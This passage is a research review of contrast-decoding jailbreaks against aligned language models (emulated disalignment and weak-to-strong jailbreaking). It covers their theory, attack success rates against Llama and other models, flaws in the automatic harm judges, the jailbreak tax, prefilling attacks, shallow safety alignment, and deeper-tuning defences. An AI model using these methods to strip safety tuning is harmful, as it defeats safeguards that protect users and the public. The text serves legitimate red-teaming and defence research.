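A small model can meet the first assumption without being very capable. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts a 50% chance that an investment will double in value. If half of all investments do, the forecaster is calibrated, though it can't tell good investments from bad ones. A more discerning forecaster predicts 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the rest. Its predictions average 40%, while the calibrated forecaster's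 average 50%, so we can tell that they need correction before we know how the investments turned out.

Kong and colleagues proved that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two forecasters cannot both be calibrated. They also used base models to correct the chat versions of three 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 40% on common benchmarks, without using the correct answers. Their method needs many predictions in advance, whereas the correction in the jailbreaking theory applies to one prediction at a time.

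### Why multiplication is the best rule

Cross-entropy is the loss that pre-training minimizes. For each token in the text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lu and colleagues asked which way of combining the three models' predictions guarantees the largest reduction in this loss compared with the large aligned model alone. The guarantee must hold for every relationship between the models that satisfies the two assumptions.

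The answer is the weak-to-strong formula with γ = 1. Their proof covers many kinds of loss, but for cross-entropy a short version is enough. Write L for the large aligned model's probabilities, u for the small unsafe model's and s for the small safe model's. The combined prediction is

new(y) = L(y) × u(y) / (s(y) × Z)

where Z is the sum of L(y) × u(y) / s(y) over all tokens. If token y occurs, the loss falls by

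ln(new(y) / L(y)) = ln(u(y) / s(y)) − ln Z

By the first assumption, tokens occur with the frequencies in u, so the first term averages Σ u ln(u/s), which is KL(u‖s). By the second assumption, L averages s, so Z averages Σ s × u/s = Σ u = 1. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so ln Z averages at most ln 1 = 0. Subtracting ln Z therefore cannot lower the expected reduction in loss below KL(u‖s).

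No other rule can guarantee more. In the least favorable case, the large model always gives the same predictions as the small safe model and so provides no extra information. The best possible prediction is then u, and switching from s to u reduces the loss by exactly KL(u‖s). (The theorem in the paper prints the difference between the two losses the wrong way round, but the proof has the right direction.)

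In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the guaranteed gain is 0.511, which is the KL divergence calculated earlier by averaging over the base model's distribution. If the large model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 in half of the relevant contexts and 0.82 in the other half, its average still matches the small aligned model's 0.9, but the gain rises to 0.578.

### How far the theory explains the attack

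Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so Lu and colleagues also derived a weaker guarantee. Let t be the true frequencies of tokens before safety tuning and m the large aligned model's average prediction. Applying the small models' ratio to m gives a corrected average, c, and the expected gain is at least

KL(t‖m) − KL(t‖c)

This is the large model's original error minus the error that remains after the correction. It depends on the small models only through their ratio, so both can be wrong about the facts as long as their errors cancel in that ratio. If the ratio is misleading enough, the bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees any improvement.

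*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the first assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should make base models calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss, for example by lowering its confidence on questions where it is 70% confident but only 60% accurate. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, sampling several answers to each and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning during instruction tuning systematically broke this calibration, and so did asking a base model to reason step by step.

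These results concern factual and mathematical questions, which have right answers. They don't show that a small base model accurately predicts how text would continue after a harmful request, or that a small aligned model predicts the average behavior of a larger one.

The theory also fits the training-free variant better than the more successful one, which uses a small model fine-tuned to comply with nearly every harmful request. Base models refuse many of those requests, so the fine-tuned model is not calibrated to behavior before safety tuning. Recovering that behavior perfectly would bring back the refusals. The optimality result also does not cover values of γ above 1, which, like ED, push past the base model's behavior. The theory can explain why dividing one small model's probabilities by the other's is a sensible way to undo safety tuning, but it does not explain an ASR of 99%.

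Lu and colleagues could not observe the outcomes before safety tuning, so they measured attack success instead. Their small unsafe models were chat models altered so that they no longer refused, so the experiments test the formula more than the assumptions behind it. A rule that is optimal for prediction can also make a weak attack. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, attacks using each of the existing rules succeeded less than 30% of the time, while a modified rule did better.

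## What the harm scores measure and what they miss

The harmful rates for ED and the success rates for weak-to-strong jailbreaking come from automatic judges. These judges apply different tests, most of which do not establish whether a response would help someone do harm.

### How the judges decide

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which Zhao and colleagues used to measure their success rates of over 99%. The two judges in the ED experiments evaluate content instead. OpenAI's moderation tool checks only the response for categories such as harassment and hate, while Llama Guard also evaluates the query.

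Later studies use judges built for jailbreak research. Lu and colleagues used several. One is a HarmBench classifier trained to detect whether a response fulfills a harmful request. Another is a rubric grader, a general-purpose language model that scores each response against written criteria.

Suppose a user asks how a local custom began, and the model insults an ethnic group instead of answering. The phrase list counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. The moderation tool flags the reply as hate, and Llama Guard probably flags it too, since nothing in the question excuses the insults. A rubric that rewards specific, usable help with a harmful task would give the reply almost no credit.

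The flag is justified, as it was for ED's hateful reply about Thanksgiving. But a single harmful rate combines hateful text and competent help with a crime, which are different harms.

Zhou and colleagues' sample outputs show that this can happen even when the dataset labels the query harmful. One such query is a general question about abandoned buildings. All three baseline methods only described such buildings, but ED's reply drifted into hostile claims about race and crime, and both judges flagged it. The reply counts as harmful output on a harmful query, although the user asked for nothing dangerous and received no useful information. One example can't show how common such cases are, and the paper doesn't break down the flagged responses by type.

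Responses were also limited to 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, which is enough for an insult but short for detailed technical instructions. The limit may have cut off useful help that would have come later, or hidden a collapse into nonsense. ED's harmful rates therefore measure how often a pair of models produces short text that a content filter would flag, in reply to safe as well as harmful queries, but not how good the help is.

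### Willingness and capability

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separate two conditions for a dangerous response: the model must be willing to answer, and it must be capable of giving a useful answer. Their rubric grader decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

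score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that complies with ratings of 2 for specific and 4 for convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. A response that complies but has the lowest rating on both gets zero, the same as a refusal.

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 prompt jailbreaks. Five people rated each response, and the study treated the median rating as the correct answer. The table gives results for five of the nine judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive average error means the judge overstated how successful the jailbreaks were.

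| Judge | Average error | Average size of error where people saw some harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.20 |

The phrase list gave the most generous scores. Among the existing evaluators, only the moderation tool clearly understated success. It rarely flagged harmless responses but missed most of the harmful ones, probably because instructions in calm, neutral prose contain little for a content filter to detect. ED's results may therefore count hostile but useless replies while missing polite ones that help a great deal. The size of the tool's error on ED's output is unknown because none of the 17 jailbreaks works the way ED does. The rubric also had an advantage in this comparison because Souly and colleagues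 designed it to measure the same quality they wanted people to rate.

Two further tests showed why the judges disagree. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety tuning removed, using harmful requests. Dolphin already answered such requests without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores had to come from its ability. They also tested the same jailbreaks on GPT-4o, using harmless general-knowledge questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse, but a judge that checks only for refusal still gives those jailbreaks full credit.

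The requests can distort the results. Zhao and colleagues used AdvBench for their main results, and 24 of its 520 requests ask for much the same bomb-making instructions. Their second collection, MaliciousInstruct, includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Answering such a request is little evidence that a model is unsafe.

### When judge error looks like a stronger attack

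A judge with a constant error could still rank attacks correctly. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a judge's errors can differ from one model or attack to another. If h is the true share of harmful responses, the share that the judge flags is on average

flagged = (detection rate × h) + (false alarm rate × (1 − h))

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. In one example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it flags 60% of one model's responses and 46% of the other's. This happens when the detection and false alarm rates are 90% and 30% for the first model and 76% and 16% for the second.

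The same arithmetic applies when comparing ED with the base model alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of each one's responses give real help with something harmful, and the judge flags 80% of those. Of the rest, it wrongly flags 10% of the base model's and 30% of ED's, because ED's are more hostile. The flagged rate then rises from 24% to 40%, about as much as Zhou and colleagues measured, although the amount of real help hasn't changed. Nobody has published the human labels needed to tell how much of the measured increase comes from wrongly flagged hostile responses.

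Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that their scores are accurate. Zhou and colleagues report similar trends from their two judges as the contrast strength changed, and suggest that the trends may therefore hold more generally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, for several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Their accuracy was generally close to chance. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right between 45% and 58% of the time, depending on the model.

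These figures look much worse than those of Souly and colleagues, partly because the samples differ. The newer audit included only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, so it shows how judges perform on difficult cases rather than on all responses. Its human labels also measure willingness more than capability, since a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

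One remedy in the audit multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after this correction. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed.

### Different judges and different numbers of attempts

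*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. It tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench and three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3 30B following the StrongREJECT rubric.

Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for the classifier only translated the request back into English. But requests set inside a science-fiction story had a higher success rate under the rubric (37.3%) than under the classifier (0%).

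The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each request 100 times without any jailbreak, and counted a request as a success if the judge accepted the answer selected for it. The success rate was 100% by the phrase list, 50% by the rubric, and about 42% by one person's informal reading. With a single attempt per request, it was zero by both the phrase list and the rubric.

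If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues used this formula to criticize a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The comparison between weak-to-strong jailbreaking and the search over sampling temperatures has a similar problem. The search had 20 chances at each request, so a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce its overall rate of 80.3%. Zhou and colleagues averaged ED's harmful rates over the five runs instead of picking the most harmful response. This keeps repeated attempts from inflating the rates, but it also means they understate what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

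Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment or check the Qwen3 grader against independent labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. None of their eight attacks combines the probabilities of two models. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to ignore when a result depends only on refusal phrases, as the attack success rates for weak-to-strong jailbreaking do. The GPT-4 ratings reported with those rates are better evidence of harmful content.

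### The jailbreak tax

Checking whether a response to a dangerous request is correct takes expertise, and publishing a verified answer would be a risk. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training models to refuse harmless mathematics questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on questions paired with refusals, after which the 70B model refused 95.5% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then attacked the models and checked the answers against the known solutions.

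The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses under attack:

tax = 1 − (accuracy under attack / normal accuracy)

Normal accuracy is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse. Accuracy under attack covers only the questions the attacked model answers, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% of its answers right under attack, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

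Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was highest for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. When the model was fine-tuned to resume answering mathematics questions, it lost little accuracy, so the refusal training had suppressed the ability without destroying it.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less capability when jailbroken, at least between 8 and 405 billion parameters. More recently, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Across 28 prompt jailbreaks, the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

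### Mathematics under weak-to-strong steering

Lu and colleagues applied this test to the weak-to-strong formula with γ = 1, which they call the multiplicative rule. Their target was a 70B Llama 3.1 model trained to refuse mathematics. The small "unsafe" model, or helper, was the ordinary 8B chat model, which answers mathematics questions, and the small "safe" model was an 8B version trained to refuse them. They used 300 questions from GSM8K and 300 from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

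| | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | MATH level 3 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small helper alone: correct | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Large model before refusal training: correct | about 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Large model under attack: answered | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Large model under attack: correct | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Jailbreak tax | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.41 |

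(The tax implies the value of 0.89 for GSM8K.)

GSM8K is too easy to show whether the large model contributed anything. The attacked model answered 86% of the questions correctly, but the small helper answered 85% on its own, so an attacker could have done about as well with the helper alone. On the level-3 problems, the attacked model got 56% right and the helper got 37%, a gap much too large to be chance on 300 questions. The attack recovered mathematical ability that the helper lacks. This is stronger evidence that the large model contributed than the low word overlap between large and small models' answers to harmful requests.

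Lu and colleagues attribute the negative taxes, which make the attack appear to improve the model, to a selection effect. Harder problems need longer answers, which hit the token limit more often, and the attacked model may also refuse these problems more often. Leaving out unanswered questions therefore makes the remaining set easier.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a model normally gets right 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Under attack its ability is unchanged, but it answers all the easy questions and only half of the hard ones. It gets 45 + 5 = 50 of those 75 right, or 66.7%. The tax is 1 − 66.7/55, or −21%, even though the model has not improved.

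Selection does not fully explain the published figures. The "correct" rows count unanswered questions as wrong, yet the attacked model scored 0.56 on level 3, above the original model's 0.52. A difference of 0.04 on 300 questions is about what chance would produce. The original model's score may also be too low. Nikolić and colleagues measured 77.1% for Llama 3.1 70B on level-3 problems, compared with 52% here. If their figure is used as the original model's accuracy, the tax at level 3 is about 24% instead of −12%. That comparison is also unfair, because whatever lowered the original model's score, perhaps the token limit, probably lowered the attacked model's score too. The safest conclusion is that the attack caused little loss of accuracy under the conditions of this test.

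The test also favors the attack. The two small models differ mainly in whether they refuse mathematics, so their ratio contains a fairly pure refusal signal. ED reverses a more mixed signal, and it pushes past the base model instead of only undoing refusals. No published work appears to have measured ED's jailbreak tax, so the small loss in this experiment can't be taken as an estimate for ED.

### What to report for each pair of models

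A useful evaluation would show what the attacker gains over simpler options. For ED, the simpler options are the aligned model alone and the base model with the same prompt. For weak-to-strong jailbreaking, they are the large aligned model and the small unsafe model, each used alone. Every option should get the same requests, token limit and number of attempts. Reporting success rates for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts would distinguish the benefit of a better attack from the benefit of more attempts.

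Evaluations should report results separately for safe and harmful queries, and for hostile text and competent help. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. For ED, people would label a random sample of responses from both the base model and the combined pair, including responses the judge did not flag. These labels would give the judge's detection and false alarm rates for each, and show whether the increase in harmful output remains after correcting for the judge's errors.

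Measuring capability requires a test with known answers that is hard enough for a small helper to do clearly worse than the large model. Researchers should report the share of questions answered, the share of all questions answered correctly, and the tax, with normal accuracy measured under the same settings. To remove the selection effect, they can also compare the two models on only the questions both answered.

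## Why the attack works where prompt jailbreaks fail

Contrast attacks produce harmful text with model families whose aligned versions resist most prompt jailbreaks. Three explanations are likely, and all may hold at once. A prompt has to get the aligned model itself to comply, whereas a contrast attack changes how every token is chosen. The base model keeps the knowledge that a chat model is trained to withhold, and it refuses less often. Safety tuning is also often shallow, meaning it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

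### Success rates compared

Zhou and colleagues compared ED with only one prompt attack on the aligned models, a system prompt telling the model to be malicious. That prompt produced average harmful rates of 5.5% for Vicuna, 2.1% for Llama-2-chat, 11.1% for Mistral-Instruct and 9.0% for Beaver, compared with 27.0% to 57.6% for ED. But a hostile instruction is a weak jailbreak, so these figures don't show that ED beats stronger prompts.

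Zhao and colleagues compared weak-to-strong jailbreaking with four prompt attacks on Llama-2-chat. GCG uses gradients to search for a string that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. Prefix injection asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, SelfCipher frames the conversation as an exchange in cipher, and DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional stories.

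The comparison also includes the temperature search described earlier and two similar searches. One varies how many of the most likely tokens the program may choose from (top-k), and the other varies the total probability those tokens must reach (top-p). The table gives results on AdvBench.

| Attack | 13B: ASR (%) | 13B: GPT-4 rating | 70B: ASR (%) | 70B: GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25.4 | 2.59 | 56.2 | 3.15 |
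| Prefix injection | 31.2 | 2.29 | 3.4 | 0.35 |
| SelfCipher | 25.4 | 2.38 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| DeepInception | 32.4 | 2.51 | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| Best temperature | 94.0 | 2.43 | 80.3 | 1.75 |
| Best top-k | 95.9 | 2.64 | 61.9 | 1.13 |
| Best top-p | 94.8 | 2.57 | 61.3 | 1.23 |
| Weak-to-strong, base model | 39.8 | 3.44 | 35.7 | 3.36 |
| Weak-to-strong, fine-tuned | 99.4 | 3.84 | 99.2 | 4.07 |

The fine-tuned variant clearly outperforms every prompt attack. The sampling searches come close to its success rate on the 13B model, but their output is much less harmful.

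The evidence is weaker for the training-free variant, which is more like ED. It beats the best prompt attack by only 7 percentage points on the 13B model and trails GCG by 20 points on the 70B model, although GPT-4 rated its responses as more harmful than GCG's on both models. Small differences in these ratings mean little, given the impossibly low values noted earlier.

The success of prompt attacks also varies between studies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG had an ASR of 65.6% on AdvBench and 36.5% on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, against the 7B version of Llama-2-chat. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 34.5% for GCG against the same model on 200 HarmBench requests, and between 0.5% and 7.5% for three other automated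 prompt attacks. Most prompt jailbreaks fail on Llama-2-chat, but GCG, which uses a gradient search, often succeeds.

### Unequal access

These comparisons favor the contrast attacker, who has far more access than most prompt attackers. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a black-box attacker as one who can only send prompts and observe the output, while a white-box attacker can also use gradients or change a model's neurons and activations. Prefix injection, SelfCipher and DeepInception need only black-box access, while ED needs the full next-token distributions of two models.

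*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) groups weak-to-strong jailbreaking with attacks that use output probabilities. Such attacks need less access than gradient attacks but may become less effective when a service restricts what users can see. A prompt jailbreak with a low success rate can therefore threaten a hosted service more than a contrast attack that its users cannot run.

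GCG is a fairer comparison because its search also requires the model's weights. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR on HEx-PHI from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. An attacker who can run this training has little need for a prompt search or a contrast attack.

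ED also requires the base model, which the attacker could prompt directly. Part of ED's advantage over a jailbroken aligned model therefore comes from using a different model. The table uses Zhou and colleagues' average results for harmful queries to separate this part from the contribution of the contrast.

| Family | Aligned model, hostile prompt (%) | Base model, hostile prompt (%) | ED (%) | Gain from changing model (points) | Gain from contrast (points) |
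|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 10.1 | 31.7 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-2 | 3.4 | 32.1 | 45.8 | 28.7 | 13.7 |
| Mistral | 20.8 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Alpaca | 16.7 | 42.0 | 62.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |

Giving the hostile instruction to the base model instead of the aligned one accounts for about two-thirds of ED's total gain over prompting the aligned model in the two Llama families, just over half for Alpaca and just over a third for Mistral. In three of the four families, then, anyone who downloads the base model can get most of that gain by prompting alone. Only the remaining gain needs an explanation that involves contrast.

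The objection applies less to weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because that attack doesn't require a large base model. If a developer releases only the aligned version of a large model, an attacker cannot switch to its base, so prompt attacks are a reasonable comparison. However, Meta had released the base versions of the Llama-2 models used in these tests.

### What the base model keeps

Qi and colleagues' results support the idea that base models comply more readily than aligned ones. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4 judged 68.6% of base Llama-2 7B's responses and 85.4% of base Gemma 7B's to be harmful, compared with 0% and 2.1% for their aligned versions.

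These rates don't contradict the 48% average refusal rate that Kissane and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models, requests and scoring methods.

The aligned model keeps the harmful knowledge too. Six gradient steps on 100 examples are too few to teach a model the facts needed to answer hundreds of other harmful requests, so the fine-tuning must mostly have restored access to knowledge the model already had. This matters for weak-to-strong jailbreaking because the large model in that attack is the aligned one. The earlier mathematics test by Lu and colleagues fits this explanation, since the attacked model solved problems that its small helper could not.

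Prompt attacks and contrast attacks may target the same aligned model, so the model's knowledge alone can't explain why prompts fail. The difference must lie in how each attack gets past the refusal.

### Control over every token

A prompt attacker chooses the aligned model's input, but every output token still comes from that model's distribution, so stronger refusal training makes the attack harder. The ED formula divides by the aligned model's probability, so the same training makes an ED attack easier.

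Suppose again that the base model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each, and that further tuning raises the aligned model's probability of "Sorry" from 0.9 to 0.99. The aligned model's probability of opening with "Sure" then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while ED's rises from 0.9 to 0.99 at α = 1.

The contrast also continues to have an effect after the opening of the answer. For example, if a long answer has 20 points where a model could stop and refuse, a jailbroken aligned model with a 5% chance of stopping at each point finishes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. A base model with a 1% chance of stopping at each point finishes 82% of the time. Contrasting the two at α = 1 reduces that chance to about 0.2%, so the answer is completed 96% of the time.

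Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of the response and the aligned model continues alone, show how much this later control might matter. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the openings of harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

A short prefilled opening was enough to get harmful answers to about half of the requests, with no control over the rest of the response. But lengthening the opening from 20 tokens to 40 made almost no difference, and the ASR stayed below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no prefilled text. The aligned model apparently still recovered in some cases, so an attack that acts throughout the response might succeed more often.

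Zhao and colleagues describe weak-to-strong jailbreaking as an automated form of prefilling, because the small unsafe model supplies an opening that fits each request, so the attacker doesn't have to write one.

### Evidence that safety tuning is shallow

Qi and colleagues found that aligned models tend to open their refusals in the same way. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

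The team tested whether these openings are enough to make a model safe by starting base models' responses with them and letting the models continue.

| Opening written into the response | Base Llama-2 7B: harmful rate (%) | Base Gemma 7B: harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

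When their responses started with the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the aligned ones. They had already learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline don't usually go on to help. Safety tuning can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening more likely, without changing what follows.

The next-token distributions suggest that this is roughly what happens. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model's predictions are close to the base model's.

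Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy they had fine-tuned to answer more than 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the KL divergence between the two models fell as the response got longer. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap increased with length. Most of the tokens an unsafe model would choose are therefore already among the aligned model's top candidates, and an attack only has to change their order.

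This second measurement is more relevant to the fine-tuned weak-to-strong attack than to ED, because it shows what harmful fine-tuning changed rather than what safety tuning changed. Zhao and colleagues also report that the 13B chat model diverged further from the unsafe 7B model than the 7B chat model did, and suggest that the larger model resists harmful input better. But models of different sizes would differ somewhat anyway.

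The aligned and base models differ less at later tokens, but the difference is not negligible. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. It fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. If it stayed at 0.5 for another 200 tokens, those tokens would contribute a total of 100, compared with 9 from five opening tokens at 1.8. Most of the total difference could therefore come after the opening, even though the opening determines whether the model refuses.

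Much of this later difference is probably stylistic. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. The most common were punctuation, formatting marks and ordinary words, and few were explicitly harmful. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 such tokens at each of the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth position onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They compared base Llama 3.1 with chat Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version. ED raises the probability of all these tokens, so late in a response it may affect formatting more than harmfulness.

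### Why training produces shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues point out that standard training has no way to reward safety beyond a response's opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, who don't naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

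Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue in the direction a response has already taken. Formally, they assume that for any small number ε, there is a position in the response after which the base model gives each next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε.

A model learns little from tokens it can already predict. When training raises the probability p of a token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 95 times larger for the first word. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption and with small enough training steps, supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the distributions over later tokens close to those of the base model.

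Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. The team measured the probabilities that base Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at roughly 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.5 still produces a push of 0.5, about half as strong as the push on an unexpected first word. The theory can therefore explain why learning weakens along a response, but not why it would almost stop.

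Bach and colleagues attribute the weakening to the structure of the training loss. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect it receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A later token contributes mainly to its own term, and its gradient has to pass through a longer context. This effect would occur with any text, whereas Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on how predictable the text is.

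If predictability is the main cause, training on later text that the base model does not expect should change the later tokens. An example of such text is a refusal that follows the start of a harmful answer.

### Tuning that reaches later tokens

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half of the responses refused immediately, and the other half began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behavior. After training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers, and several attacks became less effective.

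| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens written into the response | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens written into the response | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The results support the shallow-alignment explanation for prefilling and sampling attacks, which work by getting past the opening refusal. GCG's success rate fell less on HEx-PHI, where it dropped by half. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

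Lyu and colleagues then showed that this kind of training protects the start of a response better than later positions. They inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. A version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to recover from harmful openings gave harmful output 3.8% of the time when 25 harmful tokens came at the start, but 18.4% of the time when they came partway through a refusal. With 100 harmful tokens, the figures were 20.9% and 34.3%. Training on the insertions themselves reduced the attack's success rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%.

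Deeper tuning should therefore help against an attack that intervenes briefly and then lets the aligned model continue. Its effect on ED is less clear, because any change that tuning makes at later tokens also increases the difference that ED reverses.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can diverge. A response opens with "Sorry" or "Sure". The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, while an aligned model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. After "Sure", the model either continues the harmful answer or refuses at one later point. The base model and an aligned model with shallow tuning refuse there 5% of the time, and an aligned model with deep tuning refuses 95% of the time. The table gives the probability of a complete harmful answer. The weak-to-strong attack uses γ = 1 and a small pair with shallow tuning.

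| Method | Shallow tuning | Deep tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Aligned model, with "Sure" written into the response | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Weak-to-strong attack | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Base model alone | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| ED at α = 1 | 85.5% | 90.0% |

Deep tuning defeats both the prefilled opening and the weak-to-strong attack. The weak-to-strong attack fails because the two small models' predictions match at the later point, so they can't offset the large model's return to refusing. If the small aligned model also had deep tuning, the attack would recover to 47.5%. ED does slightly better than before because it reverses the aligned model's strong tendency to return to refusing.

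Real models may not follow the example, because larger differences at later tokens also make the token-by-token approximation less accurate and can make junk tokens more likely. In the backfire experiment, ED became much less effective against the most strongly tuned models. Deep tuning could therefore weaken ED in practice, even though in theory it should make the attack stronger.

Some recent training methods for models that reason before they answer also spread safety behavior over more of the response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and making the two consistent. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses to a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Its divergence from the earlier model stayed high throughout responses to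 harmful requests but was low for general requests.

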